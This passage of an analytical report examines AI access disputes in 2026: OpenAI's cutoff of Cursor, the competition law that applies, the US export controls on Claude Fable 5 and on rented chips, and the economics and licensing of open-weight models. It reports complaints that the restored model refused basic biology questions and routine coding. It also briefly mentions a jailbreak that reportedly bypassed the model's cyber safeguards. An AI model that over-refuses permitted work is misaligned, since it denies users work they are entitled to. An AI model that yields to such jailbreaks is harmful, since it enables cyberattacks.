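Security concerns therefore explain the restriction better than a wish to exclude competitors does. Publicity may have influenced how Anthropic described the model and when it released the next one, but the evidence for this is circumstantial. Epoch AI's findings also suggest that Anthropic did not invent the danger, even if it used the danger in its marketing.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

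OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years when SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy the editor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August. It already owned xAI, which develops the Grok models, so one of OpenAI's customers now belonged to a competitor.

OpenAI's contract with Cursor had a change-of-control clause, which lets one party end a contract when the other gets a new owner. Without such a clause, a company that a supplier would never deal with could get the supplier's goods by buying one of its customers. OpenAI had a limited time to use the clause. On 28 August it gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, 76 days later, which was the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor could keep using the existing models until then but would not get new ones, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to launch.

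OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* attributes the decision to distrust of Elon Musk's companies. It states that after Musk bought Twitter, the company broke its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. SpaceX now owns xAI and Twitter, which has been renamed X.

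Cursor would be a good place to collect material for distillation because programmers use it to write, debug and review code, which produces model outputs that could help train Grok. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, finds the risk credible but points out that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misuse. It also notes that OpenAI sells a competing coding agent, Codex, which would gain from Cursor's loss. OpenAI could have been sincere about distillation and also have welcomed the extra customers.

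### Why the threat was weak

Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of the editor's traffic. Many programmers on social media found this hard to believe, and Truell had an interest in playing down the loss. The figure can also understate the harm to Cursor, because a programmer who uses an OpenAI model for only one difficult job in twenty may still switch to an editor that offers it.

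As alternatives to OpenAI's models, Cursor sold access to Claude and Gemini, and every plan included Grok 4.5, which it had developed with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Hours after the notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would increase the computing capacity behind Claude in Cursor (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*). Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less."

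Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by opening their own API accounts and paying OpenAI's standard prices. This would have been less convenient, because Cursor normally handles the billing and can choose a model for each job. OpenAI would have known who each customer was, which makes distillation easier to trace and stop.

Anthropic's promise mattered a lot to Cursor. In 2025, when OpenAI moved to buy Windsurf, another code editor, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude. IDC suspects that Anthropic treated Cursor better because it needs the computing power it rents from SpaceX. SpaceX can end that contract at short notice from early 2027. If Anthropic had treated Cursor as it treated Windsurf, Cursor would have lost the models of both leading independent developers within weeks. App makers depend more on how many developers of good models will sell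 to them than on how many good models are on the market.

### The settlement of 2 December

OpenAI let Cursor keep access to its models when the 12 November deadline arrived. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that "keeps OpenAI models available in Grok Build", SpaceX's new name for Cursor. In the statement, quoted in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also promised to bring the Astra models to more developers and businesses. It said the two companies had made technical progress and agreed on stronger protections for the use of its models and their outputs.

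A Reuters report carried by Dunya News (2026) confirms that the whole GPT-6 family would be available in the editor. Neither company disclosed financial terms.

The new protections address the complaint OpenAI made in August, so OpenAI may have gained something by giving notice. SpaceX had a reason to agree, because Cursor is marketed on its choice of models and is less appealing without OpenAI's best ones. OpenAI had a reason too, because it had been about to give up sales for little gain. Outsiders can't tell which company conceded more without seeing the terms. Programmers who used Cursor had no part in the negotiations and spent the autumn unsure which models they would have by Christmas.

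### What competition law says about refusing a customer

American law generally lets a company choose its customers, even if it is a monopolist. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It also refused to sell its competitor ordinary lift tickets at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had ended a profitable arrangement and given up sales to harm a competitor, with no legitimate business reason. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability, and plaintiffs have rarely won such cases since.

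Cursor's situation resembles *Aspen Skiing* in that OpenAI proposed to end a long and presumably profitable relationship with a competitor. But OpenAI had no monopoly over coding models. It also gave a business reason, with examples, and was still willing to sell to Cursor's users at its standard prices, whereas the Aspen company refused to sell even at full price. An American court would very probably have rejected an antitrust claim.

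European law asks more of dominant companies. Under *United Brands* (1978), a dominant supplier may not cut off a long-standing customer that follows normal commercial practice and places ordinary orders, unless it has an objective justification. *Bronner* (1998) sets a stricter test for a competitor that demands access to a dominant company's facilities. In that case, a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice said it could insist only if three conditions held:

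1. The refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper.
2. The larger company had no objective justification.
3. The network was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute, even an inferior one.

The small newspaper could use the post or sell through shops, so it lost.

Cursor fails the third condition even more clearly, since it had Claude, Gemini and Grok. It could try to avoid that condition by citing the 2025 ruling on Android Auto, which relaxed the test for platforms built for others to use. OpenAI's API fits that description fairly well. But Cursor would still have to show that OpenAI was dominant, which is hard to reconcile with its own claim about the 5%. European rules on switching between cloud services wouldn't help either because, as Constantin pointed out in August, they only protect customers who choose to leave a provider.

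The excluded banks had a stronger argument that they lacked substitutes. For some weeks in spring 2026, perhaps only GPT-5.5-Cyber came close to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI restricted access to that too. But a short lead over competitors is weak evidence of dominance, and Anthropic doesn't compete with banks, so it gained nothing in banking by turning them away. A bank could argue instead that Anthropic had put it at a disadvantage against JPMorganChase, an argument close to Nagel's point about equal terms. The bank would then have to prove that the disadvantage affected competition between banks, but few customers choose a bank based on how it tests its software.

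A security start-up that was refused Mythos might have the strongest claim of all if it competed with Claude Security, Anthropic's own service, which now runs on Mythos 5.2. The refusal could directly weaken a competitor. Anthropic would reply that it has to vet anyone who wants a tool for writing exploits. That is a serious justification if Anthropic applies the same standard to everyone, which a regulator could test by comparing accepted and rejected applications.

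Even a good competition claim would have come too late for most of those excluded in April. Competition cases usually take years, and even the European Commission's unusually fast order against Meta took about six months. The Bundesbank and the finance ministers could do more for the banks than a competition authority could, because the White House had blocked the wider release and they could lobby it.

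## US export controls on rented chips and on Claude Fable 5

A government can stop a sale that both the supplier and the customer want. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline worldwide. Fable 5 came back nearly three weeks later with tighter safeguards. Since 19 November, the department has also required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are.

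### How an export licence reaches a rented chip

An export licence is a government's permission to send a certain item to a certain recipient. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for most civilian technology that also has military uses. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS can grant an application, with or without conditions, or refuse it. For some sales it applies a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve.

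Export license conditions can affect people who only use the chips remotely. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming it would deny licenses to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell. It now reviews applications case by case, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an applicant must list any customers from China, Russia and several other countries who will rent the chips remotely.

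American controls also apply to a chip after its first sale. A Malaysian company that has bought Nvidia chips may need a licence to send them on to Thailand (a re-export) or to hand them to another company in Malaysia (an in-country transfer). Controls can also cover information. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a French colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to France, known as a deemed export.

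Renting used to be a gap in this system, because a company in Shanghai can send its work over the internet to chips in Malaysia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions from 2009 to 2014, which held that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence to receive advanced chips, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). But Chinese companies could still rent chips that others owned. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS clear authority over remote access.

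In June, without waiting for the bill, the government treated access to a model as an export in itself. In November it took the more conventional approach of requiring a licence for the chips, so suppliers have to consider who will rent them.

### The order on Fable 5

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for vetted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers |
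| 26 June | A second letter let approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdrew the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the first letter, which covered all foreign persons worldwide, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A card payment or an internet address suggests where a user is, but not their nationality.

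Business accounts make the problem harder because one API account can serve all of a software firm's customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every internal tool that could call the two models, including any that automatically switch to the newest model. A foreign employee who used such a tool could put the company in breach.

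The government acted because it had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Amazon researchers reportedly found it, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Amazon competes with Anthropic but is also one of its investors and suppliers, so it probably had little to gain from a shutdown. The Next Web also mentions, citing anonymous sources, a possible fear that a China-linked group would use the jailbreak.

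Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, it gave access to the model's ability to find unknown flaws and write working exploits. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the demonstration the company reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. If so, the shutdown prevented little harm. But Anthropic had a product to defend, and it says the government gave it only verbal evidence, so outsiders have little to check its account against.

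Anthropic also objected to the standard and the procedure. It doubts that any developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it argues that a rule allowing a recall over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants this done under a law with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

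The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless presents the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believed that foreigners could use the jailbreak to get dangerous abilities, the cautious response was to stop access first and settle the technical questions later, because the government could reverse a mistaken shutdown but not an attack. This is a good argument for a pause of a few days, but a less convincing one for a pause of nearly three weeks, particularly if other models could provide the same help.

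The legal basis was also unusual. Mayer Brown believes the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and says that treating API access as an export was also novel. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk from such services has some factual basis, but it found no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew the order so soon that the courts may never decide whether the department had the power to issue it.

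### What customers outside the US lost

For most everyday work, customers abroad lost little. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have become dependent on it. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available, so a software firm that had just moved from Opus to Fable could move back.

The partial release of Mythos 5 in late June discriminated against foreign organisations. It covered only approved US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. A French engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use the model again, but a French power company could not. The first organisations abroad regained access in mid-July.

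In return for the government withdrawing the order, Anthropic promised to tell officials about malicious activity, to find and fix security risks, and to work on standards for later models. It also added safeguards that pass some cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes complaints that the returned model refused basic biology questions and handled fewer coding tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding would go to Opus and promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work.

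These conditions applied to customers everywhere, but the US was the only government that had negotiated them. A German company that tests banks' security, for example, now had to consider that Anthropic might mistakenly report it to a foreign government, because its prompts can look like preparations for an attack.

On 26 June, OpenAI began releasing its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It limited the release at the government's request, without being ordered to. The government had just shut down a competitor's best model, which may have influenced OpenAI's decision. But OpenAI might have agreed anyway, because an executive order of 2 June had already set up voluntary cooperation of this kind.

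### Who needs a licence for rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text of the November rule to unusual sources, the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

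The rule applies when a data centre provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or whose parent company has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. For a single chip, this is roughly:

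total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. This is small for an AI developer. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which match the H100 in raw speed.

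Suppose a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor has 5,000 H100s. It can rent 500 of them to Chinese developers and stay below the threshold, but not 1,000. Spreading the 1,000 over several buildings that share work as one system wouldn't help, because the rule adds linked data centres together. If the operator ran the buildings separately, its customers would struggle to train one large model across them. They could still use each building to run models that answer questions from the public, so the rule will probably restrict training more than everyday use.

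Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips knowing that they will go to such a data centre must apply for a licence. That could be Nvidia, a server maker or a reseller. The requirement also covers later changes of use. If the Johor operator bought its chips for Malaysian customers and then signs a large Chinese one, it may need a licence even though the chips stay where they are. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

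The US rules on rented chips exempt the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A Chinese video app can therefore keep renting chips to recommend videos, but it would need a licence to train a large chatbot on those chips.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The stated reason is "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one even if it has no Chinese customers. One reason for the exemption is that the US can monitor and punish American companies more easily. But the exemption also gives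 the hyperscalers, already the largest owners of AI chips, an advantage abroad.

### The effect on Chinese developers

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The average age of its newest model would then rise from three months to at least six.

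The forecast describes a complete loss of access, which the rule does not require. Moonshot could still rent capacity below the threshold, or from an operator that gets a licence. It could also use chips in China, though companies there own only a small share of the world's AI computing power. A year is therefore better read as the company's estimate for a bad case.

A second Chinese developer, Z.AI, was already behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to American AI companies' better safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore slowing Chinese developers before the November rule took effect, so the rule's own effect will be hard to measure.

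Z.AI still released a new model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It is based on an older model with 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If that is true, the shortage has pushed Z.AI towards models that need less computing power. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is more pessimistic, because Chinese developers now face restrictions on both American chips and the outputs of American models.

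Some of the chips that Chinese companies give up will go to other customers. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia were approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones. According to one index, the rent for an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. SpaceX also cut its prices around that time, so the rule was at most one of several causes of the drop.

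### American buyers first, or no Chinese buyers at all

The GAIN AI Act, proposed in 2025, would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill.

The January 2026 rule on the H200 contains a weaker version of the same idea. An exporter must certify that US supply is sufficient, and the computing power it sends to China cannot exceed half of what it ships to American customers for domestic use.

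Giving American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for chips would most help the American companies that can already pay the most. It would help a small company less than it might seem, because in a shortage like that of spring 2026, a start-up would still have to compete for each chip with OpenAI, Anthropic and the hyperscalers.

Congress has since moved towards an outright ban on selling the best chips to China and other countries of concern. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill includes three export control bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to those countries for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location. The Match Act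 deals with chipmaking equipment, which ASML sells.

Congress had not yet passed the bill on 9 December, but The Business Times expected it to do so within days. Support grew after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer, is under investigation over such diversion and denies wrongdoing. Supporters wanted the controls in the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). China had objected to the plan in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

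### Security and dependence on Washington

Supporters of export controls start from the military uses of AI. A model that writes working exploits would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. An AI company cannot easily tell which customers work for one, while governments have staff and secret information to help identify them. Supporters also want to keep the American lead in AI, since a country that is ahead has time to repair its own software before its rivals have equally capable models. Computing power is practical to restrict because AI developers need so much of it and few companies make the chips.

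The US government answers to American courts and voters for its export controls, while Anthropic does not answer to them for its choice of customers. But people in Malaysia or Germany cannot vote in American elections, and their governments may have trouble getting US officials to consider their objections. The June order applied to close allies as much as to China.

Malaysia has a lot at stake because investors have put nearly $100 billion into its data centres since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. An unnamed former project manager told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-East Asia might never be built, but a property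 consultant in Johor said that investors had become choosier and had not left.

Neither Malaysia nor Singapore openly defied the rule. Malaysia told its data centres to comply. After the US blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November, Malaysia told the data centres not to serve any of the seven. Singapore's government said it does "not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Both governments may agree with the policy, but they also had a strong reason to cooperate, because the rule's possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion include import restrictions and further licence requirements.

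Poorer countries could also have to wait longer for cheap new models. Moonshot and Z.AI publish open-weight models, and Chinese open-weight models are among the cheapest available. If these companies release new models half as often, a small firm in Kenya that cannot afford GPT-6.2 Astra will have to use an older model for longer, even though the US did not intend to restrict Kenya.

Export controls that are too broad can also weaken the US lead they are meant to protect. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that when the US limits access to its best models, other countries have a strong incentive to build their own or find less restrictive partners. They may not be able to do so, however, because they would probably need Nvidia's chips.

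The requirement for data centres with large Chinese customers is the easiest to defend, because it has a numerical threshold and targets the companies the US is worried about. The licence requirement for Malaysian or Brazilian companies with no Chinese customers is harder to justify. The US could instead exempt any operator, American or foreign, that lets inspectors check who rents its chips. The June order is the hardest to defend, since it cut off the whole world over a jailbreak whose seriousness was disputed. Anthropic's customers also had no warning of it, whereas data-centre operators and foreign governments have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the November rule.

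## Open-weight models and public computing as alternatives

A customer who fears another shutdown like that of Fable 5 can try to replace the model's supplier or the owner of the data centre. Downloading an open-weight model ends the dependence on the supplier, because the developer can't switch off other people's copies. But the customer still needs chips to run the model, and most would have to rent them. A government can build data centres for public use, but it also needs a good model to run in them. Switzerland has managed both on a modest scale. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a public consortium there that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code.

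### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model 93 days behind the closed models on public sale as of 3 December 2026. The comparison uses an Artificial Analysis index that scores old and new models on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Fable 5.2 led with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind. The lag grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

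Other tests show longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated a cybersecurity lag of six to seven months in October, based on Z.AI's GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models in spring 2026.

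The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, even unintentionally, and it may then do worse on unfamiliar work. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. If the same correction applies to Raschka's figure, Kimi K3.1 Pro is nearly six months behind. Six months also seems a sensible estimate for a customer whose tasks don't resemble a benchmark.

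An average hides large differences between kinds of work. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports a score of 1,769 for the model on a test of professional knowledge work, slightly above Fable 5's 1,743. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can write working exploits, the card lists 130 of 869 tasks solved for GLM-5.3 with the longer time limit and 247 for Fable 5. The Italian technology firm noze points out in its own *GLM-5.3* that Z.AI did not run the closed models on ExploitGym itself, so the two numbers may not be strictly comparable.

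A six-month lag hardly matters to the furniture shop, because a model that could book a lorry in June can still book one in December. It matters more to a bank whose attackers may have newer models than its security team. Open weights also help attackers, and nobody can withdraw them once they are published. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the organisation's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI held back the weights because of this risk, but published them 11 days after announcing the model. By comparison, Anthropic gave defenders nine weeks between Mythos Preview and the general release of Fable 5.

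The gap could widen again. Open developers partly depend on distilling closed models, and the delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5 suggests that tighter safeguards already slow these developers down. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, distinguishes two ways to stay within a few months of the leader. A developer can do all the research itself, only more slowly, which costs nearly as much as leading. Or it can learn from the leader's models, which works only as long as the leader sells them.

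### What it costs to run GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters. Z.AI publishes a version that stores most of them in 8 bits (one byte) each, so the weights take up roughly 753 gigabytes. The model uses only about 40 billion parameters for each token, which saves a lot of computation, but all 753 billion have to be in memory because the model may use different ones for the next token.

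A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so the model doesn't fit. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300s have about 2,300, which leaves plenty of room for the text of ongoing conversations. Z.AI's own instructions for *GLM-5*, a model of similar size, also spread the 8-bit version across eight chips. At the late November rent of $7.19 an hour for a B300, the server costs:

8 × $7.19 = $57.52 an hour, or about $42,000 for a month of 730 hours

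The alternative is to buy tokens from a company that already runs the model. Featherless' *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists $1.40 per million input tokens, $0.26 for cached input and $4.40 for output. The 20-step task that costs $2.18 on GPT-6.2 Astra has 100,000 new input tokens, 950,000 cached ones and 20,000 output tokens. At these prices it costs 14 cents, 25 cents and 9 cents respectively, for a total of about 48 cents. (Featherless limits a conversation to 32,000 tokens, so the customer would have to shorten the task or find another host at a similar price.)

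The table assumes 210 such tasks per agent each month, as before.

| Way to use GLM-5.3 | One agent, per month | 100 agents, per month | Cheaper than tokens from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy tokens from a host | $100 | $10,000 | – |
| Rent a server all month | $42,000 | $42,000 | about 420 agents |
| Rent a server for 168 working hours | $9,700 | $9,700 | about 97 agents |

The table leaves out the engineers who keep the server running, and it assumes that one server can handle 420 agents, which would take careful tuning. The last row also depends on a provider that rents by the hour, but CoreWeave reportedly wanted three-year commitments during the spring shortage.

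A small firm is therefore better off buying tokens. The task then costs 48 cents, about a fifth of the price on Astra but only slightly less than the 55 cents it costs on OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The saving over Sol is small largely because the host charges 19% of its normal input price for cached input, while OpenAI charges 5%. A large firm that keeps its servers fully used around the clock can save much more.

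Developers who work with open models most often name cost as a difficulty. In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla, 27% cited high computing or infrastructure costs, 23% cited the complexity of deployment, and 17% said the models weren't good enough. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it might have been expected to report more favorable results.

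Open weights still protect customers who never run a server. When DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August, a customer who objected could look for the same model at another host, whereas a customer of Anthropic who dislikes the price of Fable has to change models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. But hosts need chips too, so a chip shortage can still mean higher prices or slower answers for their customers.

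### The licence of GLM-5.3

A developer can attach conditions to weights that it gives away. In June 2026, the week of the Fable 5 order, Z.AI's founder, Jie Tang, launched GLM-5.2, saying "The path to AGI must never be enclosed by high walls" (Invezz, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Ten weeks later, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 under its own licence.

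The new licence follows the MIT text almost word for word, with one added condition. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, reprint the clause in full. It applies to a company that meets both of these tests:

- The company or any of its affiliates runs a "Model as a Service" business.
- The company and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $10 billion over any consecutive 12 months.

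Such a company must pass Z.AI's security review before it uses GLM-5.3 "for any commercial purpose". Z.AI decides what the review covers and how to conduct it, but must do so reasonably.

According to noze, which read the licence file, "Model as a Service" means giving outsiders access to run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. A company may build the model into a finished product, such as an assistant for planning deliveries, and may pass requests on to a host that runs the model; neither counts as "Model as a Service".

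Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to models and earn far more than $10 billion a year, so the clause applies to them. A small host like Featherless can ignore the clause unless it has a large affiliate. Brand and Lambert mainly object that the English text never defines "affiliates". If Nvidia bought a fifth of a small host, for example, the host's lawyers could not be sure whether Nvidia's revenue counted. The Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law defines, but that may not reassure an American company.

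Z.AI has a plausible security reason for the clause, given what GLM-5.3 can do to Firefox. But the clause is poorly suited to that purpose, because a small host can serve the model to criminals without review and anyone can download it. Z.AI also sells access to GLM-5.3, and a hyperscaler with cheaper computing power could take its customers. Its competitors have been more open about wanting a share of the money. Moonshot requires companies that offer Kimi K3 as a service to sign a commercial agreement, and MiniMax asks for one above a revenue threshold. Google and Meta, by contrast, have moved their open models to Apache 2.0, a permissive standard licence.

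The practical effect may be small. A company that distrusts the review can keep using GLM-5.2, since Z.AI can't revoke the MIT licence on copies it has already released. The company can also fine-tune GLM-5.2 further. Z.AI did this to produce GLM-5.3, which has the same base model and owes all its gains to later training. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash also has an MIT licence, and by 2 September people had downloaded it nearly five times as often as the full model. Banks and public bodies that buy software only through a big cloud company are the most likely to lose out.

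### Why Nvidia pays for open models

Nvidia has committed $26 billion over five years to open-weight models and their infrastructure, according to Tunguz, who cites a March 2026 WIRED report based on regulatory filings. Part of the money pays for Nemotron, Nvidia's own family of open models. The commitment averages $5.2 billion a year, a little over a quarter of what Anthropic was spending on research and development in the first half of 2026.

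Tunguz also lists $13 billion for Hugging Face, the main website for downloading open models, and $7 billion for the "model factory" of Poolside, a developer of coding models. These two claims are weaker because the WIRED citation covers only the $26 billion, and Tunguz doesn't make clear whether Nvidia bought the companies or invested in them.

Nvidia's motive for supporting open models is easier to establish. Companies often gain when products used alongside theirs become cheaper. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits from cheap models, much as a seller of printer ink benefits from cheap printers. Nvidia also wants many buyers, which is probably why it invests in neoclouds too. If closed developers won the whole market, they and their cloud partners would order most of the world's AI chips and could bargain hard or switch to Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Thousands of companies running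 open models themselves have much less bargaining power, and most of them can't design a chip. Tunguz calls open weights Nvidia's "structural defense against its own cloud customers." Leicht made a similar point in an interview with Reed for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

Nvidia's money therefore makes the market for models more competitive and can also strengthen its hold on the chip market. A customer who leaves OpenAI for Nemotron has more freedom to choose a host, but the host will probably run the model on Nvidia hardware. If Nvidia came to own Hugging Face, it could also influence which models and chips developers find easiest to use. Still, an open model can harm its sponsor's interests, because nobody can stop a competitor from adapting it. Z.AI's model card for GLM-5.3 includes instructions for running it on Huawei's Ascend chips.

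### Europe's gigafactories

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI gigafactories for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. The Commission uses the term "gigafactory" for a computing centre with around 100,000 advanced AI chips, so seven would have about 700,000.

If these were Blackwell chips, each would count as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents, for a total of about 1.75 million. Google alone owned around 5 million at the end of 2025, so the seven gigafactories together would have about a third as much computing power as Google, and almost exactly as much as OpenAI was using at the time. The world's stock of computing power would also be much larger by the time they opened. If it kept doubling every nine months, it would reach about 160 million H100-equivalents by spring 2028, and the gigafactories would account for about 1% of it. Newer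 chips might raise this to 2% or 3%.

The budget looks tight even for this. Google's 2024 Blackwell order worked out to about $37,500 per chip. At that price, 700,000 chips would cost about $26 billion, which leaves little for buildings, networks and power lines. For comparison, Anthropic's contract with SpaceX alone will cost about $37 billion a year.

The gigafactories also won't be free for the public to use, because governments will pay only part of the cost and the private investors who pay the rest will want paying customers. European companies could rent computing power from a provider that is subject to European law and doesn't sell a competing model, which has some value after the events of June. But Nvidia would probably supply the chips, and the US could require a licence for them.

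### Who gets time on public computers in the US

The US has a much smaller programme for researchers, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research, started it as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and a group of companies. Researchers and teachers at American universities, nonprofits and public bodies can apply, as can small companies with certain federal research grants.

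Applicants write a short proposal explaining the project and the computer it needs. Reviewers judge whether the project fits the programme's aims, the team is ready to start, and the request is reasonable. Successful teams get a fixed amount of free time on a particular system. An award of 10,000 chip-hours, for example, would run one eight-chip server for 52 days. That is enough to fine-tune a small model or test an existing one thoroughly, but not to train a model like GLM-5.3.

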